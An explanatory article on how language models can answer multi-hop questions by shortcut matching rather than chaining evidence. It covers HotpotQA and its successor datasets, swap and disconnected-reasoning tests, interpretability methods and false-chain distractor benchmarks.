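# Shortcut matching versus evidence finding in multi-hop question answering by language models

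## What multi-hop questions ask, and how a model can skip a step

A multi-hop question requires at least two facts to answer, and a reader can look up the second only after finding the first. Researchers use these questions to test whether language models can combine information from several places. However, a correct answer does not prove that the model combined the facts. The model may have found the first fact and used it to find the second, but it may instead have matched names or words in the question to nearby text, or recalled a link between the question and the answer from its training data.

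*HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) contains about 113,000 questions that crowd workers wrote from Wikipedia passages. One asks what government post the woman who portrayed Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell* later held. It comes with ten passages. Two are gold passages, which the makers of the dataset marked as needed for the answer. The other eight are distractors, which a search program picked for the words they share with the question. They resemble the evidence but do not support the right answer.

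Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conditional Self-Attention for Query-based Summarization*, print all ten passages. The film passage describes a 1945 comedy with Shirley Temple, then 17, as Corliss Archer. The passage on Temple lists her later posts as ambassador to Ghana and to Czechoslovakia and as Chief of Protocol of the United States. The dataset counts Chief of Protocol as the answer, which is a little arbitrary because an ambassador also holds a government post. Temple, whom the question does not name, is the bridge entity, meaning the person, place or thing that the first fact identifies and the second fact is about.

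The first lookup matches names. The question and the film passage both contain the film's title and the role, and there is no better way to find that passage, so name matching alone does not count against a model. The second lookup cannot work this way, because the Temple passage does not contain "Corliss", "film", "government" or "position". Evidence finding means identifying the bridge entity and using it to find the answer, so the second lookup depends on what the first one returned. If the film passage had named a different actress, a model that finds evidence would have looked up a different passage.

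*Verification Without Sufficiency* (Kumar, 2026) works through the same question, then scores the passages for 543 two-step HotpotQA questions by their similarity in meaning to the question. Gold passages like the one on the film scored higher than distractors about 93% of the time. For gold passages that contain the answer, the figure fell to 80%, where guessing would give 50%. When questions compared two things and named both, the figure was 97% for either kind of passage, so the drop comes from the question not naming the subject of the answer passage.

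### Three shortcuts

Shortcut matching means reaching an answer through shared names, shared words, answer type or a stored association, without using the bridge entity. A model could answer the Corliss Archer question in any of these ways.

A model might take its answer from the passage that shares the most words with the question. Here that is the film passage, which names no government post. Among the passages that do name one, the best matches are distractors. The phrase "government position" occurs in the passages on the Lord High Treasurer, the Secretary of State for Constitutional Affairs and the Village Accountant, an office in rural India. Word overlap therefore leads to a wrong answer on this question, although it works whenever the right answer happens to appear next to the question's wording.

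Similar titles can also mislead a model. Xie and colleagues trained a summariser on HotpotQA to pick out the sentences that support an answer. For this question, it returned a sentence on Temple's fame as a child actress and another on *A Kiss for Corliss*, the sequel to *Kiss and Tell*. It left out *Kiss and Tell* itself and the sentence listing the posts Temple held. One output is not enough to tell why, but the sequel's passage shares the words "Kiss", "Corliss" and "film" with the question.

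A subtler way to skip a step is to use the type of answer the question calls for. Here, that is a post that some person held. Three distractors describe posts, but none names a holder, and Temple is the only person in the ten passages who held office. A model could look for the one office-holder and answer Chief of Protocol even with the film passage deleted, though it would still have to choose among her three posts. *Counterfactual Multihop QA* (2022) describes similar elimination in an "until when" question. None of the other passages contains a range of dates, so a model can infer that the remaining passage must be the evidence without having read it.

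The last shortcut doesn't use the passages. During training, a model may have seen the film, the role and the post in the same biographies of Temple often enough to store a direct link from "Corliss Archer" to "Chief of Protocol". *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of "Dante" and "Florence", which appear together so often that a model can link them without knowing the fact that connects them. In multi-hop questions, the link goes directly from the first entity to the answer. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of multi-step reasoning, treats this as a main form of shortcut.

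### The swap test

Three of the four strategies can give the same answer on the original passages, but editing the evidence can make their answers differ. Suppose a researcher changes the film passage so that an invented actress, Ruth Calloway, plays Corliss Archer. The researcher also adds a passage saying Calloway later became Director of the Mint, and leaves the Temple passage unchanged.

| How the model gets its answer | Original passages | After the swap |
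|---|---|---|
| Evidence finding | Chief of Protocol | Director of the Mint |
| Word overlap | A post from a passage with the words "government position", such as Lord High Treasurer | The same post as before |
| Answer type | Chief of Protocol, if it picks that one of Temple's posts | No fixed answer, since Temple and Calloway both held office |
| Stored link | Chief of Protocol | Chief of Protocol |

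*A Kiss for Corliss* also stars Temple, and its passage describes the film as a sequel to *Kiss and Tell*, so leaving that passage unedited leaves a clue pointing to Temple. A control should also add the Calloway passage without changing the *Kiss and Tell* passage. If the model then answers Director of the Mint, the cause is something other than the edit to the *Kiss and Tell* passage, perhaps the new passage's position in the prompt.

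An answer of Chief of Protocol after the swap is harder to interpret than the table suggests. The model may have a stored link from the film to the post. Or it may have remembered from training that Temple played the part, ignored the edited passage, and read her post in the Temple passage. In that case it did use a bridge entity, but not the one in the edited passage. Changing Temple's post in her passage as well, say to Surgeon General, would distinguish the two explanations. A model using the stored link would still answer Chief of Protocol, while a model that remembered Temple and read her passage would answer Surgeon General.

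Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025) found in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* that models often relied on stored knowledge alone when given multi-hop problems with changed facts. A model that can follow a chain through a text could therefore still fail the swap test, because the edit contradicts what it learned about a famous film.

If every entity is invented, the text no longer contradicts what a model learned in training. *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) replaced the people, places, numbers and dates in 100 Wikipedia introductions with fictitious ones and kept the structure of the questions the same. Some questions required arithmetic or reasoning about dates rather than a chain of entities. All nine models did worse on the reasoning questions whose answers changed, with drops of up to 15.7%. Their wrong answers on the fictitious versions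 were rarely the answers that fit the original article. Familiar names therefore seem to help, but mostly not by letting a model recall a memorized answer.

### Answers from text and answers from memory

The swap test applies to questions that a model answers from supplied text. If someone asks about Corliss Archer without supplying any passages, both facts have to come from the model's parameters, the numbers set during training. With no passages to edit or match against the question's wording, the stored link becomes the main alternative to evidence finding. Researchers call it latent reasoning when the model combines the two facts without writing down Temple's name.

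*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) includes a transcript of a model answering this question from memory, step by step. The model correctly wrote that Shirley Temple played the part, then incorrectly wrote that she held the position of Chief of Staff. It appears to have followed the proper route but lacked the second fact. A score based on final answers would rank it below a model that produced the correct answer, Chief of Protocol, from a stored link.

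One way to test whether a model took both steps is to ask it for the intermediate fact separately. Meng, Mohammed and Monz (2026) did this in *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* with Gemma 3 27B, giving it only the gold passages. They first removed every question that the models in the study could answer with a passage missing. With everything in English, the model got the first sub-question wrong (the equivalent of "who played Corliss Archer?") and the second one right in 7% of the cases where its two-hop answer was correct. With questions in Chinese and at least one passage in another language, the share rose to 33%.

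Those cases look like shortcuts, but Meng and colleagues also measured how much the probability of the right answer changed when they erased parts of the text. For questions in English, the passage with the bridge entity still had at least a third of the two passages' combined effect. So a model can fail to name the bridge entity on request and still use the passage that contains it. Erasing text doesn't show whether the model uses the name itself or something vaguer, such as the topic.

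### How an attention head reads and writes

Researchers also look inside the network. A transformer, the design behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a list of numbers, for each. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this vector the residual stream, because every layer adds its output to what is already there. An attention head is a component that transforms information from earlier tokens and copies it to the current one.

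Write $x_i$ for the vector at the current token and $x_j$ for the vector at a token that the head might read. The head computes a score for each $j$ and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left(x_i^{T} W_Q^{T} W_K\, x_j\right)}{\sum_{k \le i} \exp\left(x_i^{T} W_Q^{T} W_K\, x_k\right)}$$

It then adds a weighted sum to the current token:

$$h_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

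Training sets the four matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$. The vector $W_Q x_i$ is the query and $W_K x_j$ is the key. Their dot product, the score, is large when the vectors point in the same direction. (Working models also scale the scores by a constant.) If a head's scores for "Temple", "Waldo" and "Treasurer" were 4, 2 and 0, the weights would be about 87%, 12% and 2%, so a modest lead in score gives a word most of the weight.

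The product $W_Q^{T} W_K$ is the QK circuit, which determines which tokens the head reads. $W_O W_V$ is the OV circuit, which determines what the head writes after reading. "Read" and "write" are just names for these multiplications. The two circuits can do unrelated things. For example, a head that gives nearly all its weight to "Temple" might write her name into the current token, or only the information that a person was mentioned. Elhage and colleagues separate the circuits by running a model twice. They record the attention weights $A_{ij}$ on the first run and hold them fixed on the second, so any change in a head's output comes from the OV circuit.

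Matching by word overlap needs only one attention head, whose query for "position" matches the key for the same word in a distractor. Evidence finding plausibly takes at least two heads in sequence. The first matches the film's title in the question to the film passage, and its OV circuit writes information about Temple into the residual stream. A head in a later layer then computes its query from the updated vector, so the query contains information about Temple and can match her passage even though the question does not name her. Elhage and colleagues showed how earlier heads can redirect later ones in this way, but in attention-only models with at most two layers. Large language models have other computation between the heads.

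The attention weights $A_{ij}$ are easy to plot, but a plot is not enough to explain how a model answers the Corliss Archer question. A head could put most of its weight on "Chief of Protocol" because of Temple's name or because of a general match to government posts, and the two plots could look identical. Researchers were already arguing in 2019 over whether attention is enough to explain a model, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recount in *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

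### Features, probes and interventions

A feature is a direction in a model's internal activity that tends to represent one recognisable concept, such as Shirley Temple or public office. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature more broadly as any subspace of the activity, and experiments have to establish whether it means anything.

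Researchers can look for a concept with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict something, such as the actress's name, from the model's internal activity. If the probe succeeds, the information is present, but this is a correlation and doesn't show whether the model uses it. A probe might well recover "Temple" from the activity at the last token of the question because an attention head copied her name there from the passages, even if the model got its answer by searching for office-holders.

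The gap between what a probe can decode and what a model uses can be large. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examines a probe that separates true from false statements in Gemma 2 9B. Disabling features that mattered to both the probe and the model's behaviour flipped up to 27% of outputs, compared with 6% for an equal number of features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random features. Conversely, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that in an image model that counts objects, probes recovered little about the count from some places in the middle layers, although replacing the activity there changed the model's answer.

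Ablation means disabling a component, or replacing its activity with an average, to see whether a behaviour depends on it. If the model stops answering "Chief of Protocol" when a researcher ablates an attention head, that head contributed something, but perhaps only by keeping the output grammatical. If the answer doesn't change, the head may still have contributed, since another head may supply the same information.

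Activation patching is more specific. The researcher runs the model on two prompts that differ in one fact, records the activity at some point in one run, and inserts it at the same point in the other. For the swap test, both prompts would include the passage on Calloway, and only the name of the actress in *Kiss and Tell* (and in its sequel) would differ. If activity from the Calloway run changes the Temple run's answer to Director of the Mint, that activity carried the actress's identity into the second lookup, since damage to the network alone would hardly produce that answer.

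*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that the direction of patching determines what is tested. Inserting activity from the altered run into the original run tests whether the original activity is necessary for the answer, while inserting the original activity into the altered run tests whether it is sufficient to restore the answer.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) ran such a test in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, using chains of two to six lookups among made-up names. The model, Qwen3-4B, wrote out each step. When they changed the entity in a written step, the final answer changed to the one implied by the edit in 88.2% of cases. When they left the text alone and patched the model's internal activity at that step, the answer changed this way in 76.9% of cases, compared with 11.3% for the same patch at a random position. Editing the text may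 have had a larger effect partly because the edited word stays in view, where the model can read it again. The gap between the two methods was widest on two-hop chains, at 20 points, so editing text may overstate how much a model relies on a written step in two-hop questions like those in HotpotQA.

According to Joshi and colleagues, a probe shows that a concept correlates with some internal activity, while an intervention shows that changing the activity changes the output on the prompts tested. An intervention does not rule out other mechanisms, and a head that carries the bridge entity in one set of questions may play no part in another.

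## HotpotQA and the datasets built to replace it

Yang and colleagues had good reason to expect HotpotQA's questions to require two passages. They searched Wikipedia for pairs of articles in which the opening paragraph of one links to the other, showed both paragraphs to a crowd worker, and asked for a question that needed both. The linked article usually supplied the bridge entity. In about a quarter of the tasks, the worker instead saw paragraphs about two things of the same kind, such as two basketball players, and wrote a question comparing them.

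Yang and colleagues also tried to filter out easy questions. They moved 18,089 questions into the training set, mostly from workers who tended to write questions that needed only one paragraph. They then trained models on the rest and drew the test questions only from those the models could not answer with confidence. In a sample of 100 questions from the development and test sets, they judged that about 6% could be answered from just one of the two paragraphs.

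The distractors were the weak point. The search program chose them after the worker had written the question, and nobody made sure that these eight passages contained a plausible wrong answer. As a result, a question can require two facts in principle but have only one candidate answer in its ten passages.

Researchers found this out between 2019 and 2021 with models that had been fine-tuned on thousands of the dataset's own questions and could learn its regularities. Those models were much smaller than today's large language models, which usually answer from a prompt without such training, so the scores below are not estimates for current models.

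### Answering from one passage

*Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (Min, Wallace and colleagues, 2019) presents a model that could not combine passages. It used BERT, a language model from 2018, to read the question with one passage at a time. For each passage, it produced a candidate answer and a score for "no answer here", then returned the candidate from the passage with the lowest score.

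This model reached 67.08 F1 on HotpotQA's validation questions, while the best system on the public leaderboard had 69.76 on the hidden test questions. F1 measures the overlap in words between a model's answer and the correct one. It combines the share of the model's words that are correct with the share of the correct words that the model gives. For example, "United States Chief of Protocol" would score 75 if the correct answer were "Chief of Protocol".

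People could also do well without one of the gold passages. Min and colleagues gave graduate students 200 questions with a bridge entity. Students who saw all ten passages scored 87.37 F1, and a second group, who did not see the first gold passage, scored 82.06.

To find out why, Min and colleagues sorted 100 such questions by hand:

- 27 required both steps.
- 35 had weak distractors, so that usually only one passage contained the right type of answer. Their example is the Corliss Archer question.
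- 26 contained redundant detail. One describes the founder of a company at length, but the company had only one founder, so its name is enough.
- 8 asked for a single fact.
- 4 had wrong or ambiguous answers.

Comparison questions held up better. On those that Min and colleagues classed as truly multi-hop, the one-passage model did little better than chance.

Chen and Durrett (2019), in *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, restricted their model further, letting it read only one sentence at a time. The model had to pick a sentence that contained the answer, and it did so for 57.2% of HotpotQA questions, compared with 5.4% for a random pick. Finding the sentence is easier than finding the answer, so the figure somewhat overstates how many questions such a model could answer.

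They also turned HotpotQA into a multiple-choice test with nine wrong options drawn at random from the passages. A model that saw only the question and the options chose correctly 68% of the time, and a model that could also read the passages reached only 70%. Random options are easy to rule out, but the result is still a good reason to train models to find the answer in the text. A model trained this way reached 76% on the same multiple-choice test.

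### Adding misleading passages

Even when a dataset allows shortcuts, a model may answer some of its questions without using them. In *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, Jiang and Bansal (2019) therefore kept both gold passages and added others that would mislead only a model that skipped the first step.

One question Jiang and Bansal used asks for the headquarters of the company where the singer Sachin Warrier worked as a software engineer. The first gold passage names Tata Consultancy Services, and the second places its headquarters in Mumbai. The researchers copied the second passage, changed Mumbai to Delhi, and replaced the company's name with an unrelated title, "Valencia Street Circuit". The copy matches the question's wording about a headquarters as well as the original does, but Warrier never worked for Valencia Street Circuit, so Mumbai remains the only correct answer. The researchers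 checked 50 altered questions by hand and found none for which the false answer was defensible.

With four such passages per question, a standard model's exact-match score, which gives credit only for the whole answer, fell from 42.32 to 26.67. On questions the model had previously answered correctly, 96.3% of its new errors included text from an added passage. The score of a model also trained to mark the supporting sentences fell less, from 43.12 to 34.00. Training on altered questions raised the two models' scores on the altered test to 37.65 and 44.65.

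Jiang and Bansal found a word-matching shortcut in 26 of the 50 bridge questions they inspected. They cited the Corliss Archer question as one where such a shortcut is harder to find, since "government position" gives a model few words to match. Min and colleagues had used the same question to illustrate a different shortcut, in which a model picks out the answer by its type, so both are right.

### Measuring word overlap, and why answer type is harder to remove

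Ho, Duong Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of the Underlying Reasoning Tasks in Multi-hop Question Answering*, turned word overlap into a rule that a program can apply. Take the five words on each side of the answer and drop stopwords such as "the" and "in". Call the remaining set $S$, and call the words that it shares with the question $O$. The question has a word-overlap shortcut if

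$$|O| \ge 2 \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{|O|}{|S|} \ge 0.65.$$

Suppose a question reads "The father of the composer Ida Marsh opened a glass factory in which city in 1884?" One passage identifies the father as Tobias Reed. Another contains the sentence "Tobias Reed opened a glass factory in Leeds in 1884 and sold it to a rival." The words around "Leeds" are "opened a glass factory in" and "in 1884 and sold it". With stopwords removed, $S$ contains "opened", "glass", "factory", "1884" and "sold". The question contains the first four, so the ratio is 4/5 = 0.80, which counts as a shortcut under the rule. A model could match these words and answer "Leeds" without identifying Ida Marsh's father.

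If the question left out the year, the ratio would be 3/5, or 0.60, and the rule would miss the shortcut, although "opened a glass factory" would still be enough to find Leeds. Ho and colleagues set the thresholds by comparing the rule with their own judgement on 40 examples, so they are somewhat arbitrary.

The rule found a shortcut in 151 of 715 bridge questions (21%) from a small version of HotpotQA. Checking by hand, Jiang and Bansal found one in 26 of 50 (52%), but they looked for any keywords that pointed to a single place in the ten passages, while the rule checks only the words next to the answer.

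Rewording the sentence about Leeds would remove the overlap, but a model could still guess the answer if Leeds were the only city in the passages. To block that shortcut, a dataset needs a wrong answer that fits everything in the last step except the bridge entity, such as another city where someone else opened a glass factory. The Corliss Archer question would need other actresses who held public office. Searching for the question's words is unlikely to find them, because their passages need not mention the film or the role.

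Min and colleagues tried to find better distractors automatically. They ran their one-passage model on 50 search results per question and kept as distractors the eight passages it rated most likely to contain the answer. The model's score fell from 67.08 to 46.84 F1, and to 40.73 when the distractors also had to describe the same type of entity as the gold passages. After they retrained the model on distractors chosen in these two ways, its scores rose to 60.10 and 58.42, respectively. The retrained model relied on other cues, which the experiment does not identify. In 2023 Ho and colleagues wrote that no existing dataset prevented the entity-type shortcut, so they left that shortcut out of their own experiments.

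### Disconnected reasoning

Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?*, proposed a test that covers both shortcuts and needs no list of cues. They call it disconnected reasoning when a model gets the answer without connecting the gold passages to each other. Their example asks which country became independent when the Cold War started. One gold passage dates the start of the Cold War to 1947, and the other reports that India became independent in 1947. The test has four steps:

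1. Delete the Cold War passage, keep everything else, and record the model's answer and its confidence.
2. Put that passage back, delete the India passage, and run the model again.
3. Keep the answer that the model gave with more confidence.
4. Compare it with the correct answer.

If the result is "India", the model produced that answer without seeing both gold passages in the same run. It may have picked the only country in the text with a date of independence. When a question has more than two gold passages, the test tries every way of dividing them into two groups and counts a success if any division leads to the correct answer.

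For each question $q$, let $s_q$ be the model's score with all the passages and $p_q$ its score on this test. The part of its total that disconnected reasoning can account for is

$$\text{DiRe} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{q} \min(s_q,\, p_q),$$

where $N$ is the number of questions. Taking the minimum means that a question counts only as far as the model also gets it right under normal conditions.

XLNet, a language model from 2019, scored 71.9 F1 on HotpotQA, but disconnected reasoning could account for all but 17.5 points of that. The remainder was roughly the same for an older and much simpler model, so most of XLNet's apparent improvement over it was in answering without connecting the passages. As a check, Trivedi and colleagues ran the test on a model that could read only one passage at a time. Its score on the test nearly equalled its normal score, as expected for a model that cannot connect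 passages.

They then built a harder version of HotpotQA that also includes copies of each question with a gold passage missing, which a model has to label as having insufficient evidence. An XLNet model they trained to exploit disconnected reasoning scored 59.8 F1 on the original dataset and 40.7 on the harder one.

### What a solvable question says about a model

Even when a question can be answered from one passage, a given model may not have answered it that way. The graduate students scored 82 F1 without the first gold passage, but this does not mean that the students who had both passages ignored one of them. The one-passage and one-sentence models show that HotpotQA *allows* shortcuts, so a high score does not prove evidence finding, but their results do not establish whether any other model used those shortcuts.

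Trivedi and colleagues drew this distinction between models that can take shortcuts and models that do, and their test runs on the model under study. But how the model behaves with all the passages must still be inferred from how it behaves with one missing. A model might follow the chain when it is complete and fall back on elimination only when a passage is missing, and the test would then overstate its use of shortcuts. They also concede that the test is unfair to a model that has already learned the missing fact. A model that has learned when the Cold War began can use that date to find India with the passage deleted, and it would have used the bridge properly. This is a much bigger problem for large language models, which have learned many such dates.

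Jiang and Bansal answer the objection best because they kept both gold passages. A model that had found Tata Consultancy Services would have been unlikely to take its answer from a passage about Valencia Street Circuit. So their standard model very probably took the shortcut on most of the questions where the added passages changed its answer. On the questions it still got right, it may have either followed the chain or used a cue that the added passages did not disturb.

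### MuSiQue and 2WikiMultihopQA

The same group then built *MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021), a dataset meant to rule out disconnected reasoning from the start. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability $p$, and can guess the last step without the earlier ones with probability $r$. Doing all $k$ steps succeeds with probability at most $p^k$. With $p = 0.8$ and four steps, that is 0.41, so a model that can guess the last step half the time does better by skipping the first three. A good dataset therefore needs $r < p^k$.

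MuSiQue joins questions from five existing single-step datasets instead of asking workers to invent two-step questions. Two questions can be joined if the answer to the first is a named entity that the second mentions. For example, "Who was the first President of Namibia?" (Sam Nujoma) and "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" (Hifikepunye Pohamba) become "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?"

MuSiQue tested each pair of single-hop questions before joining them into a multi-hop question. Models first tried to answer the first question without any passage, and it was dropped if they mostly succeeded, since they could then answer it from memory. The bridge entity was then erased from the second question, leaving something like "Who succeeded ___?", and models tried to answer it using the gold passage and nine distractors. If they still found the answer, the pair was rejected because the second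 step did not depend on the first. Only 26.5% of the second questions passed.

They chained the surviving pairs into questions of two to four steps, and crowd workers wrote each chain as one natural question. Each question came with 20 passages. The distractors were gold passages for other single-step questions, so a model could not recognise evidence by its general style. The dataset has 24,814 questions, and a second version pairs each question with an unanswerable counterpart.

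2WikiMultihopQA is a year older and was built more mechanically. Ho, Duong Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps*, generated 192,606 questions from templates and Wikidata, a database of facts in the form of subject, relation and object. In one example, the facts are that Abraham Lincoln's mother was Nancy Hanks Lincoln and that her father was James Hanks. A logical rule combines them into the question "Who is the maternal grandfather of Abraham Lincoln?", which doesn't mention the mother. For questions with a bridge entity, the first passage must not contain the answer. A one-passage BERT model scored 8.7 F1 points lower on 2WikiMultihopQA than on HotpotQA.

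The MuSiQue study compared all three datasets, using 20,000 training questions from each. The scores are answer F1:

| Who or what answered | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 84.5 | 83.2 | 78.0 |
| Model with one passage | 64.8 | 60.1 | 32.0 |
| Model with passages but no question | 18.4 | 50.1 | 3.4 |
| Model with question but no passages | 19.6 | 27.0 | 4.6 |
| Model trained for disconnected reasoning | 68.8 | 63.4 | 37.8 |

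(The last row uses a different model from the XLNet experiment, hence the higher HotpotQA figure.)

The most surprising result is the 50.1 scored on 2WikiMultihopQA by a model that never saw the question. Such a model could also identify the gold passages with an F1 of 92.0, so those passages must have differed visibly from the distractors. The 2023 rule found a word-overlap shortcut in only 56 of 5,791 bridge questions in this dataset, which shows that a dataset with little of one shortcut can still be very vulnerable to another.

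MuSiQue is clearly better, and much of the improvement comes from its filtering. Without it, the one-passage model's score rose from 32.0 to 59.2. But some shortcuts remain. In the MuSiQue paper's own rerun of the filter on the finished validation questions, about a fifth of the second steps failed. The filter was also limited by what models could do in 2021, so a stronger model may well find cues it missed.

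### Training models to notice missing evidence

Other researchers changed how models are trained instead of changing the dataset. In *Robustifying Multi-hop Question Answering through Pseudo-Evidentiality Training*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2021) wanted a model to be confident only when the text supports its answer. This requires examples with and without sufficient evidence, which are expensive to label by hand.

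Examples without enough evidence are easy to make. Lee and colleagues kept only the sentence with the answer, or surrounded it with irrelevant text. To make examples with enough evidence, they used the model. They started from the answer sentence and repeatedly added the sentence that most raised the model's confidence when present and most lowered it when absent. They called the resulting labels "pseudo" because no person had checked them. The chosen sentences covered 87% of the evidence that crowd workers had marked, but about four in ten of the chosen sentences were not evidence.

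Penalizing confidence on the poor examples also lowered it on the good ones. Lee and colleagues therefore trained a second output of the network to rely on shortcuts, and trained the main output to differ from it.

On the 1,653 validation questions where a one-passage model scored zero, the new labels raised F1 from 40.75 to 44.57. On all 7,405 validation questions, F1 rose from 66.42 to 70.21. A more telling result came from giving the models single passages, which never contain the full evidence. An ordinary one-passage model scored 68.65, while a model with the new training scored 32.61 because it had largely stopped answering when it lacked support. One weakness is that a sentence can raise a model's confidence by enabling a shortcut, and the method would then label that sentence as evidence.

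### The datasets in 2026

All three datasets are still in use. *State-Centric Decision Process* (2026) tests an agent on HotpotQA and MuSiQue, and its procedure for MuSiQue rejects any answer of the wrong type, such as a reply without a number to a "when" question. This check is sensible, but answer type is also the cue behind the most persistent shortcut. *ConRAG* (2026) uses MuSiQue and 2WikiMultihopQA, and *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) reports scores on MuSiQue's 2,417 answerable development questions.

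The official test answers for HotpotQA and MuSiQue are not public, so researchers often test on the development questions instead, as *Explainable Multi-hop Question Generation* (2024) did for both datasets. Those questions and their answers have been public for years, so a language model trained on a large crawl of the web may have seen them.

Memorising questions raises a model's score without improving its reading, and an experiment in the MuSiQue study suggests by how much. The dataset was split so that no single-step question, answer or gold passage appeared in both training and test. Splitting it at random instead raised the F1 of a model that read all the passages from 42.3 to 87.3, that of the one-passage model from 32.0 to 85.1, and that of the model without the question from 3.4 to 69.5. This leakage nearly closed the gap between the model that could connect passages and the one-passage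 model, which could not. However, the overlap was with a small fine-tuning set, and a question that appears a few times in a huge training corpus may have a much weaker effect.

Even the careful division left some overlap between training and development questions. *Compositional Self-Improvement* excluded 22 training questions because they matched a development question or one of its steps. This keeps those matches out of its fine-tuning data but cannot remove anything the underlying model saw earlier.

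An easy precaution is to run the model on the questions without their passages. The 2021 model scored 4.6 F1 on MuSiQue that way, so a much higher score today would mean a model can answer many of the questions from memory. Researchers could not tell from that score whether the model had memorised the test or had learned the two facts separately from Wikipedia and combined them.

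## Tests with misleading passages and missing passages

Jiang and Bansal's false passages, such as the one on Valencia Street Circuit, lowered the exact-match score of a model fine-tuned on HotpotQA by more than a third, but they have little effect on large language models. In *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Bhuiya, Schlegel and Winkler (2024) used 2,000 of the altered questions to test three models that had not been fine-tuned on HotpotQA. Llama-2-13B went from 50.3 to 51.7 F1, Llama-2-70B went from 53.9 to 54.6, and Mixtral-8x7B stayed at 58.0.

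These results don't show that the models found the evidence. Valencia Street Circuit has no connection to the singer in the question or to any other passage, so a model might reject it as out of place without working out who employed the singer. Bhuiya and colleagues point out that although a test like this can reveal a failure, passing it doesn't establish an ability, since the test may simply be too easy. They therefore wrote false passages that connect to each other.

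### False chains

One HotpotQA question asks how many people can sit in the arena where the Lewiston Maineiacs, a junior hockey team, played their home games. The gold passage on the team names the Androscoggin Bank Colisée, and the gold passage on the Colisée gives a capacity of 4,000, with 3,677 seats. Bhuiya and colleagues added a passage in which the Maineiacs play their *playoff* games at the Maple Leaf Arena, and another in which that arena holds 4,500 spectators. A model that overlooks the word "home" can go from the team to an arena to a number and answer 4,500. (The example is slightly unfair, since a playoff game can also be a home game, but only the Colisée fits the question's exact wording.)

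To make many such chains, the researchers started with questions that earlier researchers had split into two sub-questions. They used a grammar parser to find what each sub-question asks for, such as an arena, and the details that narrow it down, such as "home". They then changed a detail, using a small language model to suggest substitutes for ordinary words and GPT-4 to invent replacements for names. Finally, they hid the original bridge entity and had GPT-4 write a pair of passages to fit the altered sub-questions, which gave the false chain its own bridge entity.

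Each false passage took the place of an ordinary distractor, so the model still received ten passages. In a user study, people had no difficulty finding the right answer among the real and false passages. The researchers also inspected 232 questions and discarded 13 with contradictory passages.

Every model did much worse:

| Model | F1 with original passages | F1 with false chains | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
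| Llama-2-13B | 45.8 | 33.8 | 12.0 |
| Llama-2-70B | 67.7 | 53.2 | 14.5 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 68.1 | 48.4 | 19.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 77.2 | 52.7 | 24.4 |

Most questions had one false chain, and some had two. With two chains (four false passages), GPT-3.5 lost 35.4 points. GPT-4 lost 14 points, even though it had written the false passages. These drops were calculated from unrounded scores.

The answer "4,500" could come from two mistakes. A model might miss a detail in the question and follow the false chain from the team to the Maple Leaf Arena to its capacity, in which case it used a bridge entity, but the wrong one. Or it might look for any passage about how many people an arena holds, which is shortcut matching.

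Bhuiya and colleagues ran a variation that helps to tell these apart. They wrote both false passages from the second sub-question only, so each offered an answer of the right type, but no false passage led to that answer. A model that had identified the Colisée would have little reason to choose another arena's capacity. Yet the four models in the table still lost 7.7 to 16.1 points, roughly two thirds to four fifths of their overall drops. Most of the drop therefore seems to come from matching the last step alone. This estimate is rough because the variation used a different subset of the questions.

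Most models did somewhat worse when the two false passages formed a complete chain than when they came from different chains and did not connect. Llama-2-13B lost 15.2 points with connected passages and 7.0 with unconnected ones. The gap was smaller for Llama-2-70B and Mixtral, and GPT-3.5 did slightly better with connected passages. So some models probably followed false chains some of the time.

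These answer passages misled the models when those of Jiang and Bansal did not, probably because GPT-4 wrote about things of the right kind. An invented arena is a believable subject for a question about seating, while a street circuit is an unlikely place for a software company's headquarters. The language models seem to have responded to whether a passage was plausible, but not always to whether it was about the right entity.

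### False chains on newer models

The models in the table date from 2022 and 2023, so their scores are out of date. In *CRiT-QA*, Yun, Kwon and Kim (2026) built a harder test and ran it on models including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025. They took questions from MuSiQue, replaced every intermediate and final answer with an invented one, and had a language model rewrite the gold passages to match. A model could no longer answer by recalling the real facts.

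Each question also has one false chain for every step, which departs from the true chain at that step. A three-step question therefore has three false chains. The one that departs at the last step has the same bridge entities as the true chain, so a model that finds them still has to check the claims about them in the final passage.

Yun and colleagues measured exact-match scores as they added each difficulty:

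| Passages supplied | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Original gold passages | 34.96 | 59.08 |
| Gold passages with invented facts | 24.77 | 50.86 |
| Invented facts and false chains | 19.30 | 47.74 |
| None | 0.00 | 0.00 |

(Elsewhere the paper gives Gemini 2.5 Pro 44.27 on the full test, without explaining the difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 40.25.)

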